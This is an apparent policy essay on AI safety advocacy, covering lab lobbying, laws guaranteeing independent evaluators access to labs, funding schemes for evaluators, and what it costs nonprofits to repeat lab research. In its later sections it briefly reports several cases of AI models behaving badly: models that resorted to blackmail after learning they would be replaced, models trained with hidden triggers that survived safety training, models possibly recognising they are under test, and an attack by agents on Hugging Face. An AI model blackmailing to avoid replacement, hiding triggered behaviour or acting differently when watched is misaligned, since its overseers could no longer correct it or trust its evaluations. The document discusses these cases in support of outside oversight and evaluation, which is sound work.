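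Business can also learn to fight in public. When Swiss voters considered an inheritance tax, business associations said it would kill small firms, the press repeated the claim, and opinion turned against the tax. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, sees something similar in AI. After a widely shared resignation in 2026, social media accounts began attacking former lab employees and others who warn about AI, accusing them of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston found signs that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the attacks, but granted that many well-funded groups also promote the warnings. Fragmented media make such contests harder for the weaker side. Salience can restrain business only if people get roughly the same news, and Culpepper worried that Americans and others increasingly do not.

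One part of the theory conflicts with the populists' habit of treating all the labs alike. Public pressure often splits an industry, and governments can then play its members off against each other. After the financial crisis, once British banks saw that the government would impose harsh structural reforms, each began to fight for its own exemptions instead of for the banks as a group. OpenAI's president and Anthropic already fund opposite sides in elections. Advocates can benefit from this split without trusting either company, but attacking both equally may reunite them.

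### Quiet persuasion without the labs

Groups other than companies can also benefit when an issue gets little public attention. Culpepper discusses research on Denmark, where powerful trade unions gained from private bargaining because their leaders belonged to the same networks as ministers and employers. Low public attention seems to favour whoever has standing with officials, and a nonprofit might earn that standing for itself.

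One of the founders of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) estimated in 2026 that 70% of its work consists of private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. The founder at first went into meetings with prepared talking points and an urgent message, an approach the founder calls "the bazooka". This can work in a parliament with hundreds of members, but in a government where three or four people matter and all know each other, one bad meeting can do lasting damage. CeSIA now tries to find out what an official is working on that month and help with it, perhaps by writing a short note or making an introduction. Months later, the official may call with a question closer to CeSIA's real concern. CeSIA is providing what Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy, but it is a nonprofit rather than a company, and it is helping the executive branch rather than legislators.

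Which policymakers to brief depends on the country. In France, the founder would rather brief a few advisers to the executive than hundreds of deputies, because the president is powerful and the EU made the main AI law. British ministers come from Parliament, so the campaign group ControlAI approaches legislators, usually by cold email. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that the group briefed more than 150 legislators in just over a year, and that 112 backed its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. Others had advised the group to talk about current issues instead.

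Officials' interest in AI safety comes and goes. Vance told a Paris summit in 2025 that he was not there to talk about AI safety, more than a year before his remark about Frankenstein. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone suggests ways to keep working when interest is low. Advocates can look for measures that also serve a goal the government already has, provided the overlap is real. For example, a security ministry may want to monitor AI capabilities, and any government may want to prepare for an AI-assisted attack on its power grid. Advocates can also draft rules that have no chance of passing yet and keep them ready for the next serious incident, and neither approach requires a lab's approval.

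It is much harder to tell whether this approach works. CeSIA points to amendments to the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which came out of the G7 group of rich democracies, and to part of a draft on AI red lines at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body. CeSIA's founder also listed larger successes from private work in AI governance, but conceded that CeSIA was not present for most of that work. A commenter who works closely with French institutions doubted that even the outcomes partly credited to CeSIA came from its actions. One of the founder's colleagues suggested that public pressure had created the opportunities. The founder partly agreed, but insisted that somebody still had to act on them.

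The commenter also complained that private work has no correction loop. Outsiders can't criticise a bad memo they haven't read, and one clumsy group can ruin a channel for everyone. An adviser who wants another invitation may also stop raising unwelcome subjects. According to the founder, Alfour criticised CeSIA for measuring its success by the number of official documents that take up its recommendations. Officials tend to adopt language they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean only that the group has learned what they like to hear. ControlAI's 112 supporters are easier to verify, but passing a law takes much more than legislators' signatures.

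The Hiroshima framework also shows a limit of independence. CeSIA worked to add questions on whistleblower protection and on the point at which a model's risks become unreasonable. A nonprofit could help write the framework's questions without the labs, but it could not make them answer, because companies' public responses are voluntary.

### Missing technical detail

Defenders of independence argue that taking advice from companies is different from letting them set the agenda. They are replying to the objection that a movement may win the argument for regulation but still write a bad law because it knows too little about the models. *ai needs guardrails not industry self rule*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, proposes that governments, unions and civil-society groups make the rules while industry contributes expertise. A legislative committee can question a lab's engineers in a hearing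 without inviting its lobbyists to draft the bill.

*Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* argues that labs became general authorities on AI policy when few people outside the labs and universities understood the technology, and few politicians cared. Governments have since set up bodies such as the EU's AI Office and hired their own specialists. Legislators can also write many useful rules without secret knowledge. They don't need to see an unreleased model to protect whistleblowers or require companies to report accidents.

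These replies work well for drafting broad duties but less well for setting test standards or danger thresholds. A company that contributes expertise chooses which facts to share, and in Culpepper's account, deference to expertise is what gives business its advantage. Populists who teach voters to distrust experts don't solve this, since safety researchers are experts too. Independent advocates lack a way to get the labs' information without the labs' goodwill, and would need a law that compels disclosure.

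### Party politics

The next objection is that an independent movement will drift to the left and lose the support of half of Congress. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a post from within the safety community, warns that demanding regulation of technology companies already sounds left-wing. Lasting laws need champions in both parties, so advocates should give each side its own reasons to care and avoid giving opponents material to use against them. That takes self-restraint, which the post considers scarce in a community that loves to argue.

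Guardrails Alliance has tried to avoid the problem by choosing targets in both parties, as *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported in October. All five of its targets lost. But the threat of "active, mobilized opposition" that *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) attributes to Guardrails Action still carried a progressive label.

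*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that polarisation matters less than people think, because a partisan who takes up an already popular issue gains from the association and does the issue no harm. Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis under fierce partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular. When Senator Bernie Sanders came out against Flock surveillance cameras, many right-wing users insulted him while agreeing with him. Trump is also likely to be president for two more years, and reaching him means reaching large audiences, most of which are partisan. For these reasons, the post favours funding groups on the right that work on AI risk.

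These examples are hand-picked, and two of them involve stopping something a president was doing, which is easier than passing a complicated law. Climate policy fits the argument poorly, because many climate measures have polled well in the United States for years while Republican leaders kept opposing them. Popularity probably protects a broad demand, such as slowing AI down, better than it protects the details of a bill, where legislators take their cues from their party. The AI debate is still less partisan than the climate debate. Hawley and Moreno, both Republicans, have each targeted a different lab without prompting from the left.

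### Sympathetic staff inside the labs

A campaign that calls the labs reckless may also drive away the employees who agree with it. This dispute is sharpest over a proposal called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Under SURA, people who believe their employer is building something that could end the world would quit at once and explain why to journalists and governments. Scott Alexander opposed it in a post in late 2026 because he wanted to preserve another plan, which needs safety-minded people to stay at the labs. In that plan, the more careful companies build powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use the lead to make it safer, and release it only when a less careful rival is about to overtake them.

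Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, answered Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He granted that Alexander's plan had a thoughtful tone, but thought it was much the same in practice as an openly nationalist race, because in both the good side speeds up so that it can act before the bad side becomes dangerous. He said he had only medium confidence in this view. His reply is a strong argument against the idea that staying in the race is a form of caution, but it doesn't settle whether a lab would behave worse after its most worried employees left.

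Advocates can stay independent on policy and oppose a company's lobbying without asking its researchers to resign. The 2024 essay argued that technical staff should stay, and technology workers are among the founders of Guardrails Alliance. Employees can also side with outsiders while keeping their jobs. When OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it, its head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, objected in public at what he called "possibly a risk to my whole career", according to TechCrunch. He was criticising his employer's tactics, though, which is a smaller step than endorsing a law it opposed.

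Anger at the companies can also spread to the people who work there. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack inspired by the same warnings about AI that once moved Altman to found OpenAI. Safety insiders condemned the attack, while some members of the public celebrated it. The article suggests that such violence may have been foreseeable, because the community raised the alarm before building a popular coalition that could turn fear into political action. On that account, unorganised anger is a greater danger to lab employees than a disciplined campaign against their employers.

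## The case for access guaranteed by law

Some people in AI policy want the law to give qualified evaluators a right to examine the labs. They accept that outsiders need information only the labs hold, but don't want access to depend on the labs' goodwill. A lab that grants access as a favour can withdraw it, and evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient.

At present the labs keep most of the discretion. Anthropic's safety framework provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for them "when available and feasible", according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Making labs publish more would help only so far. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that many important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret, so the public needs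 somebody qualified to look on its behalf. (Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that would do the looking.)

California's SB 53 shows how a disclosure law can fall short. It requires labs to report critical safety incidents to the state. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, met the reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

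But access alone doesn't make an evaluator independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams which designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, data or models were at most partly independent. That result partly reflects the method, which treats control of these resources as one criterion for independence. Still, it points to a weakness in a law that guarantees only access, because evaluators also need control over their methods and what they publish, and some assurance that they can come back.

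### Who controls the evaluation

A law can require an independent evaluation and still leave the lab in charge of it. How much control the lab keeps depends largely on who chooses the evaluator, who pays, what the lab must show the evaluator, who decides what the public can read, and what happens if the lab refuses to comply.

In Europe, companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock et al.). The company finds the evaluators, and much depends on how "adequately" is interpreted. The AI Act itself is stronger, because it lets the European Commission evaluate a model, request access to it and fine a company that refuses.

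Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, was the first law in the United States to make audits of AI labs compulsory. Starting in 2028, each large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section of the law that requires it to publish a safety framework. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the labs, but the law names no body to license auditors, and a lab can hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor could also confirm that a lab followed the rules without assessing whether its framework was any good.

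Other states have started with the evaluators. California's SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations to check AI systems against set requirements. A California Assembly committee analysis described them as "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. They must show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut's pilot, which became law in May 2026, allows up to five approved organisations to assess AI systems against state standards. Companies take part voluntarily, and those that pass can use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits.

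Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in July 2026. As introduced, the bill would have evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department assess the largest developers every six months. Many Democrats consider it a nonstarter because it would override state laws (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, October 2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

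| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must labs undergo a check? | Who approves or picks the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In effect for signatories | Yes, if they have signed | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Yes, every year | The company |
| California SB 813 | Law; designation due by 2028 | No | A state agency designates |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot programme | No | A state agency approves up to five |
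| FRONTIER AI Act | Not passed | Yes, every six months | The Commerce Department licenses |
| California AB 1 | Introduced on 7 December | Yes, for large developers | The state assigns |

None of the three state laws requires a check by an evaluator the state has vetted. Illinois requires a check but doesn't vet the evaluator. California and Connecticut vet the new verifiers, but labs can legally turn them away in both states.

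### California's plan for state-assigned evaluators

California may soon require independent testing of AI models by law. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, and on 18 November he released the results. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations, under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Independent evaluators would test models throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order a company to shut a model down in an emergency. Of the four outside experts who advised on the report, three are professors, and none is listed as working for a lab. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's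 *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session. Under the bill, the state would assign embedded evaluators, like those Amodei proposed, to every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state's emergency office could order a lab to disclose information or suspend a model's training, use or release. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill but expects its authors to fix some technical problems first.

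Model tests can't reveal how developers divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers. A second bill, SB 27, would require developers to report this each month, and independent verifiers would check the figures, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A lab that promised to put a fifth of its computing power into safety research, as OpenAI once did, would have to show whether it had kept that promise. Both bills still have to pass the legislature.

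### Government testers without a legal right

The American and British governments already test frontier models under voluntary agreements. Their institutes avoid two of the problems with the Illinois audits, because the labs don't choose the testers or pay their salaries. But a company that dislikes an institute's questions can withhold its next model, and the institute has no right to demand it.

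Government testers can also come under political pressure. The US centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. A legal right of access would not solve this problem, and could make it worse by giving politicians a way into the labs. The law would also have to protect testers from pressure by the government that employs them.

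Governments don't all get the same access either. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, run by an international network of government institutes, Singapore and Britain led the main testing and analysis. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any models. American access laws would do little for Kenya unless American evaluators shared their findings.

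### Separating who pays from who evaluates

Evaluators need money, and most of the money in frontier AI belongs to the labs. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that labs fund evaluators without choosing which ones get the money. They point to the credit rating agencies that judged mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings and could try another agency if the first didn't give them the top grade. This gave agencies a reason to be generous, and investors relied on ratings that hid the risk.

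Their alternative would work like this:

1. A law requires companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund, with larger fees for more complex evaluations.
2. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified, and for which kinds of work.
3. Evaluators bid for a job by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they will need.
4. A separately governed fund administrator chooses among the bidders on quality first and cost second. The company can object to a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
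5. The administrator pays when the evaluator completes agreed stages of work. Evaluators earn nothing extra for a favourable result, or for finding more failures.

The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) makes a related proposal for a single clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

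Other industries already pay for their own oversight. American public companies pay fees to the board that inspects their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of new medicines. By contrast, Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust it set up for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's content decisions. The trust is legally separate from Meta, but the board depends on the company to refill it.

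The comparison with public companies is limited because thousands of them pay for audit oversight, so no single payer matters much. A fund for frontier AI might get most of its income from five or six labs, all of which would have reason to lobby for lower fees. Kalkar and colleagues would eventually spread the cost by also charging businesses that use AI, because they want evaluators to check ordinary uses too, such as screening job applicants. Evaluators would then have to divide their time between catastrophic risks and everyday harms. Some in the safety community might dislike this, but the wider scope would give more people a reason to defend the system.

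### Reports and refusals

Proposals for access differ on how much the public should see. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A lab could redact confidential material before publication, but only within narrow limits. The evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full report to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court if necessary. The public would get a formal statement of the overall result and its limits, along with anonymous findings pooled from many evaluations. Their plan is tougher on companies than most, but it would probably give outside critics less information.

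The two proposals also treat refusals differently. Charnock and colleagues would have a lab explain to the evaluator why it was withholding something. Kalkar and colleagues would have the lab offer an alternative, much as EU law lets large online platforms propose other data when researchers request access. If the evaluator rejected the alternative, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. If the lab still didn't provide the information, the evaluator could report that there was too little evidence to judge, so the lab couldn't pass the evaluation by withholding it.

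The arbitrator is the better safeguard, since a lab that only has to give reasons can always find some. But the effect of a report of "insufficient evidence" depends on how much power the official who receives it has. In Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, the evaluator supplies evidence and others decide what to do about it. Without something like AB 1's emergency orders, a lab might accept the bad publicity and carry on.

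### Bank examiners and reactor inspectors

Embedded evaluators are new to AI, but other dangerous or sensitive industries have long had something similar. Charnock and colleagues cite the laws on banking and nuclear power. The banking statute lets examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The nuclear rule requires reactor operators to provide office space for government inspectors. It also gives resident inspectors the same access as regular plant employees and forbids staff to warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

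In both nuclear power and banking, the government chooses the inspectors, and the companies cover much of the cost through fees. Nuclear inspectors publish most of their reports, but bank examiners keep theirs confidential, partly because a bad report could start a run on the bank. AI evaluators may need to publish some findings and keep others confidential, since a report that describes a hole in a lab's security could help someone exploit it.

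These precedents support Karpf's objection to evaluators who have no power. A bank needs a charter and a reactor needs a licence, so refusing an inspector puts the whole business at risk. No American lab needs a licence to train a model. Advocates who want AI evaluators to have the authority of bank examiners are therefore asking for a regulator that can stop a lab, and they should expect the opposition that demand would bring.

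Even that power doesn't help if officials hesitate to use it. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

### Whether the labs would have to agree

A sceptic can object that this approach assumes, without showing, that a legislature can pass a strong access law over the labs' opposition. If it can't, advocates still need the labs' cooperation to get the law passed in the first place.

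Labs may accept evaluation while limiting what the government can do about the findings. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026, under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent" risk of catastrophe. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Under such a law, evaluators with excellent access might still find many serious problems that the government could do nothing about.

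Another danger is that a federal law would preempt state laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would require federally licensed organisations to audit frontier developers twice a year. According to Newsweek, it would also impose a three-year block on state laws about AI model development. Advocates might gain a national audit but lose California's state-assigned evaluators. Whether that is a good trade depends mostly on who would choose the federal auditors and what officials could do with the audit findings.

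Supporters can reply that a law needs to pass only once, while a lab that grants access voluntarily can reconsider at every request. Public opinion also seems to be on their side. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if AI development slowed down. But voters are unlikely to follow the wording of an emergency threshold, and Culpepper's account of quiet politics suggests that the labs would have the most influence over such details. The objection therefore has some force against strong laws, but it doesn't show that every access law needs the labs' consent.

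### Evaluators who come from the labs

Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them learned at a lab. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that qualified evaluators overlap heavily with lab staff and the contractors the labs already use. These people often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. So even if a law stops a lab from choosing its evaluator, the evaluator may still think the way the lab does.

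Rules can address financial conflicts of interest more easily than friendships. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude evaluators who own shares in the company they evaluate, or whose close relatives do, and bar evaluators from selling it advice. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditing firms. But each of these rules reduces the number of eligible evaluators, and there are already too few. Governments could train more evaluators and bring in specialists in biology, security or employment who have never worked at a lab, but there is no established system for certifying them yet.

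The methods are also immature. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. In January 2026, the best evaluations had reached only the first, at which auditors still rely heavily on what a company tells them. Nobody yet knew how to reach the fourth, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. A legislature can therefore give evaluators access to a lab years before they know how to check everything in it.

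These limits are a reason to pass a law early, because firms and universities are more likely to train evaluators if they know that labs will have to use them. Voluntary access relies on the same people and methods, so the limits are not a reason to prefer it.

### Security

Every additional person with access to a lab's systems is someone a spy or criminal could bribe, trick or hack. This is a serious objection to guaranteed access, because anyone who stole a powerful model could run it without the developer's safeguards.

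Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators can examine sensitive systems more safely at the lab, behind its physical security, than over a remote connection. But people who work in an office also see and overhear things that have nothing to do with their task. The paper suggests vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out of the building, and requiring a waiting period before they can join a competitor.

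Too much supervision could spoil the evaluation, because employees may not speak freely to an evaluator while a company escort is listening. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body or a trusted contractor carry out the security checks, so that a lab couldn't use them to exclude a critic. Evaluators who mishandled secrets could lose their designation and face legal action. The oversight body would need strong protection of its own, since it would hold full reports on every major lab's weaknesses.

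## What labs and nonprofits each have: people, compute, models, money and contacts

Even if a law gave evaluators the right to enter a lab, they would still need training, and chips to run their tests on. Nonprofits that campaign for such a law also need staff, money and time with officials. The labs have more of almost all of these resources. The size of the gap depends on which companies one counts, and the safety community could close part of it without any lab's help.

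The most reliable figures come from the lobbying disclosures that American companies file each quarter. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) adds up the filings of 11 technology companies and their trade associations. Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, gives a figure for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which has one of the largest nonprofit teams working on AI policy in Washington. Figures for the safety community's staff and spending are much rougher, because they come from organisations' websites, published grants and guesses about unpublished ones.

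| Resource | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at AI safety organisations | About 1,100 | September 2025 | Count from staff pages |
| Technical safety researchers at four labs | About 90 of 620 | September 2025 | Same count |
| Cost of training one frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars | 2025 | Transformer |
| Safety community's total spending | $400 million to $2 billion a year | 2025 | Rough estimate from grants |
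| Its spending on direct advocacy | Perhaps $20 million a year | 2025 | Rough estimate from grants |
| Anthropic's federal lobbying | $1.97 million | April–June 2026 | Issue One |
| OpenAI's federal lobbying | $1.2 million | April–June 2026 | Issue One |
| Federal lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations | $41.8 million | January–June 2026 | Issue One |
| Spending behind ARI's lobbying team | $2.81 million | Undated | Legis1 |
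| Lobbyists working for six technology companies | 324 | April–June 2026 | Issue One |
| Center for AI Policy's meetings with congressional staff | At least 406 | Two years to its closure in 2025 | The group's own tally |

The table has no row for access to models because the important differences are in what an outsider can do with a model, and no single number can measure them.

### People

About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022. By September 2025 there were about 1,100, of whom roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The count includes only about 90 technical researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. If that figure is right, about six in seven technical researchers worked elsewhere.

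The count almost certainly understates the labs' safety staff. It lists Anthropic once, with 40 people under interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and includes none of the company's policy staff. It may also leave out engineers who make products harder to misuse. It misses people outside the labs too, listing ten at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a staff member would have said 18. The labs may well employ most safety researchers, as people in the field often assume, but the published figures don't establish it.

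Far fewer people can test a frontier model. METR, Apollo Research and the British government's institute had about 100 technical staff between them in 2025. If several governments began to require evaluations at once, they would compete with each other and with the labs to hire from this group.

Many people want to work in AI safety. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field a year earlier. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. There seem to be fewer salaried jobs than people who want them.

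Nonprofits also struggle to keep the technical staff they hire. Campos and Schiff note in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that philanthropic organisations in general pay below-market wages and offer precarious work. A well-funded nonprofit can raise its salaries, but it can't offer shares, which for an early employee of a leading lab may be worth far more than any salary. Most new AI PhDs in North America already go into industry, and this difference in pay gives them little reason to go elsewhere.

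The safety community is also short of people with political skills. In AI governance, researchers outnumber advocates by at least three to one, and perhaps five to one. More than ten programmes trained safety researchers in 2025, but none prepared people to go directly into advocacy. Campos and Schiff trace this partly to the movement's origins. Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented their causes as social problems early on, while the AI safety movement began among a small elite who saw AI safety as a technical problem. Donors could start paying to train lobbyists and organisers now, without the labs' cooperation.

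### Computing power

Coefficient Giving's $205 million for AI work since January 2024 might have covered the chips to train one frontier model at 2025 prices, but not the salaries.

Few outside researchers need to do a large training run. Most safety experiments involve running an existing model many times or retraining a small one, which a university group or nonprofit can often afford. The shortage of compute matters when answering a question requires a large training run, such as whether a dangerous behavior becomes more common as models grow, or whether a new training method removes it. Outsiders must then run a smaller experiment instead or wait for a lab to publish.

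How evaluators get their computing power also affects their independence. Some buy it with grants, and others use free credits from AI developers and cloud companies. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator fully controls a grant while it lasts but only partly controls credits, because the provider can withdraw them. On this view, $50,000 from a foundation is worth more to an evaluator than $50,000 in credits from the lab it is testing.

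Public institutes are better off, though some have more than others. Their international network has published three joint exercises, and in each one the institutes that led the work also ran the models. The shortage of computing power can be severe outside rich countries. Adan and colleagues cite a 2024 United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists had enough for their work.

### What outsiders can do with a model

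Anyone can test a released model through its paid interface. A researcher can send it thousands of prompts, give it a simulated job, and record whether it lies, helps with a crime or ignores an instruction. AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations that Adan and colleagues use, sets open-ended questioning as the minimum access for a credible test. By that measure, the public already has enough access to learn a good deal about how released models behave.

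Learning why models behave as they do is much harder. AEF-1 would ideally give evaluators access to a model's internal workings, and other researchers have concluded that many rigorous audits require this access. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a test may be safe, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Someone who can examine the model's internal activity has a better chance of telling which is true than someone who sees only its answers.

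Researchers who pay for access can also lose it. A company can retire a model halfway through a study, and researchers who probe a model for weaknesses risk account bans or legal threats. Some people have therefore called for a "safe harbour", a promise by companies not to punish good-faith research.

Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Researchers can examine its internals, retrain it, remove its safeguards and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same system, and no company can cut off their access. But the best open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones by some months, and a finding about one developer's model may not hold for another's. Open-weight models are therefore better for studying how a type of failure arises than for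 checking whether a particular lab's newest product has it.

Neither route gives access to a model that a lab hasn't released, though the American and British institutes' voluntary agreements with the labs are a partial exception. Labs test and use new models internally before the public sees them. This lead varies by model, and outsiders usually can't tell how long the current one is. If models improve twice as fast, a three-month lead covers twice as much improvement, even if the labs are no more secretive than before.

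### The cost of repeating a lab's study

Nonprofits can check some lab research cheaply. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email at a fictional company, and some resorted to blackmail after reading that an executive planned to replace them. A nonprofit could repeat these tests by paying for access to the models.

Suppose the nonprofit runs each of the 16 models 100 times on each of 10 versions of the story, for a total of 16,000 runs. In each run the model reads 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) and writes 2,000. At assumed round prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, each run costs 10 cents and the full set costs $1,600. Paying another model to grade the transcripts might double that to $3,200. Researchers rarely get an experiment right the first time, so a budget that covers four complete attempts would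 be $12,800.

Two researchers working for three months, at $250,000 a year each including overheads, would cost another $125,000. That brings the total to about $138,000, less than Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in an average week that spring. Doubling the price of the models would raise the total by only 9%.

A study that involves training costs far more. In early 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described models they had trained to behave well until a cue in the prompt set off bad behaviour, which standard safety training failed to remove. To try something similar on an open-weight model, a nonprofit might rent 64 chips for ten days, or 15,360 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, one training run would cost about $46,000. Twenty runs, to cover different designs and failures, would cost about $922,000. Four researchers for six months would add $500,000, bringing the total to roughly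 $1.4 million, ten times the cost of the email study. Doubling the rental price of chips would add 65% to that total.

Even then the nonprofit would have tested a different model. If it found the same behaviour, the original result would look more general. If it didn't, nobody could be sure whether the lab had made a mistake or the two models differed. Repeating the experiment on the original model would require the lab's permission, even if a donor paid the $1.4 million.

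### Lobbying money

Four years ago neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a federal lobbyist. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million a year later, while OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million. Both companies increased their spending again in the spring. According to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent 23% more in the third quarter than in the second.

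The two labs still spend little on lobbying compared with the older technology companies. They account for about $5.75 million, or 14%, of Issue One's $41.8 million total for the first half of the year. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, also build advanced models, but their lobbyists work on child safety, privacy and many other subjects too, so only part of their spending should be compared with that of AI safety groups.

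At their early 2026 rate, Anthropic and OpenAI would together spend about $11.5 million a year to influence policy. The best guess for the safety community's spending on direct advocacy is $20 million. On those figures, the community outspends the two labs, despite its reputation for having little money.

The comparison is uncertain, though, because the $20 million comes from multiplying a guess at total spending ($800 million) by a guess at advocacy's share (2.5%). The low ends of both ranges give $4 million, and the high ends give $300 million. Federal lobbying figures also leave out what companies spend in the states, on advertising and on elections, and the industry's midterm money was many times what the two labs spent on lobbying.

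Some of the labs' money is also on the safety community's side. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards and export controls among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on that spring. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". He is right about the general imbalance, but "all" is an exaggeration.

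Totals for the whole lobbying industry are even easier to misread, because they cover every AI issue. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* reports that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI at least once in 2025. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). But software and services companies employed only 30% of the 3,500 lobbyists. The rest worked for hospitals, banks, media companies, manufacturers and others, many of which care more about copyright or data centres than about catastrophic risk. Most of these lobbyists would probably have no instructions on a bill about testing frontier models.

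### How the Center for AI Policy ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small Washington group that told Congress openly about catastrophic risk and asked for strong laws to reduce it. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent audits, tighter hardware security, emergency powers and changes to liability law. It also drafted smaller measures that were more likely to pass, such as whistleblower protections. It closed in 2025, after about two years, because it couldn't raise enough money.

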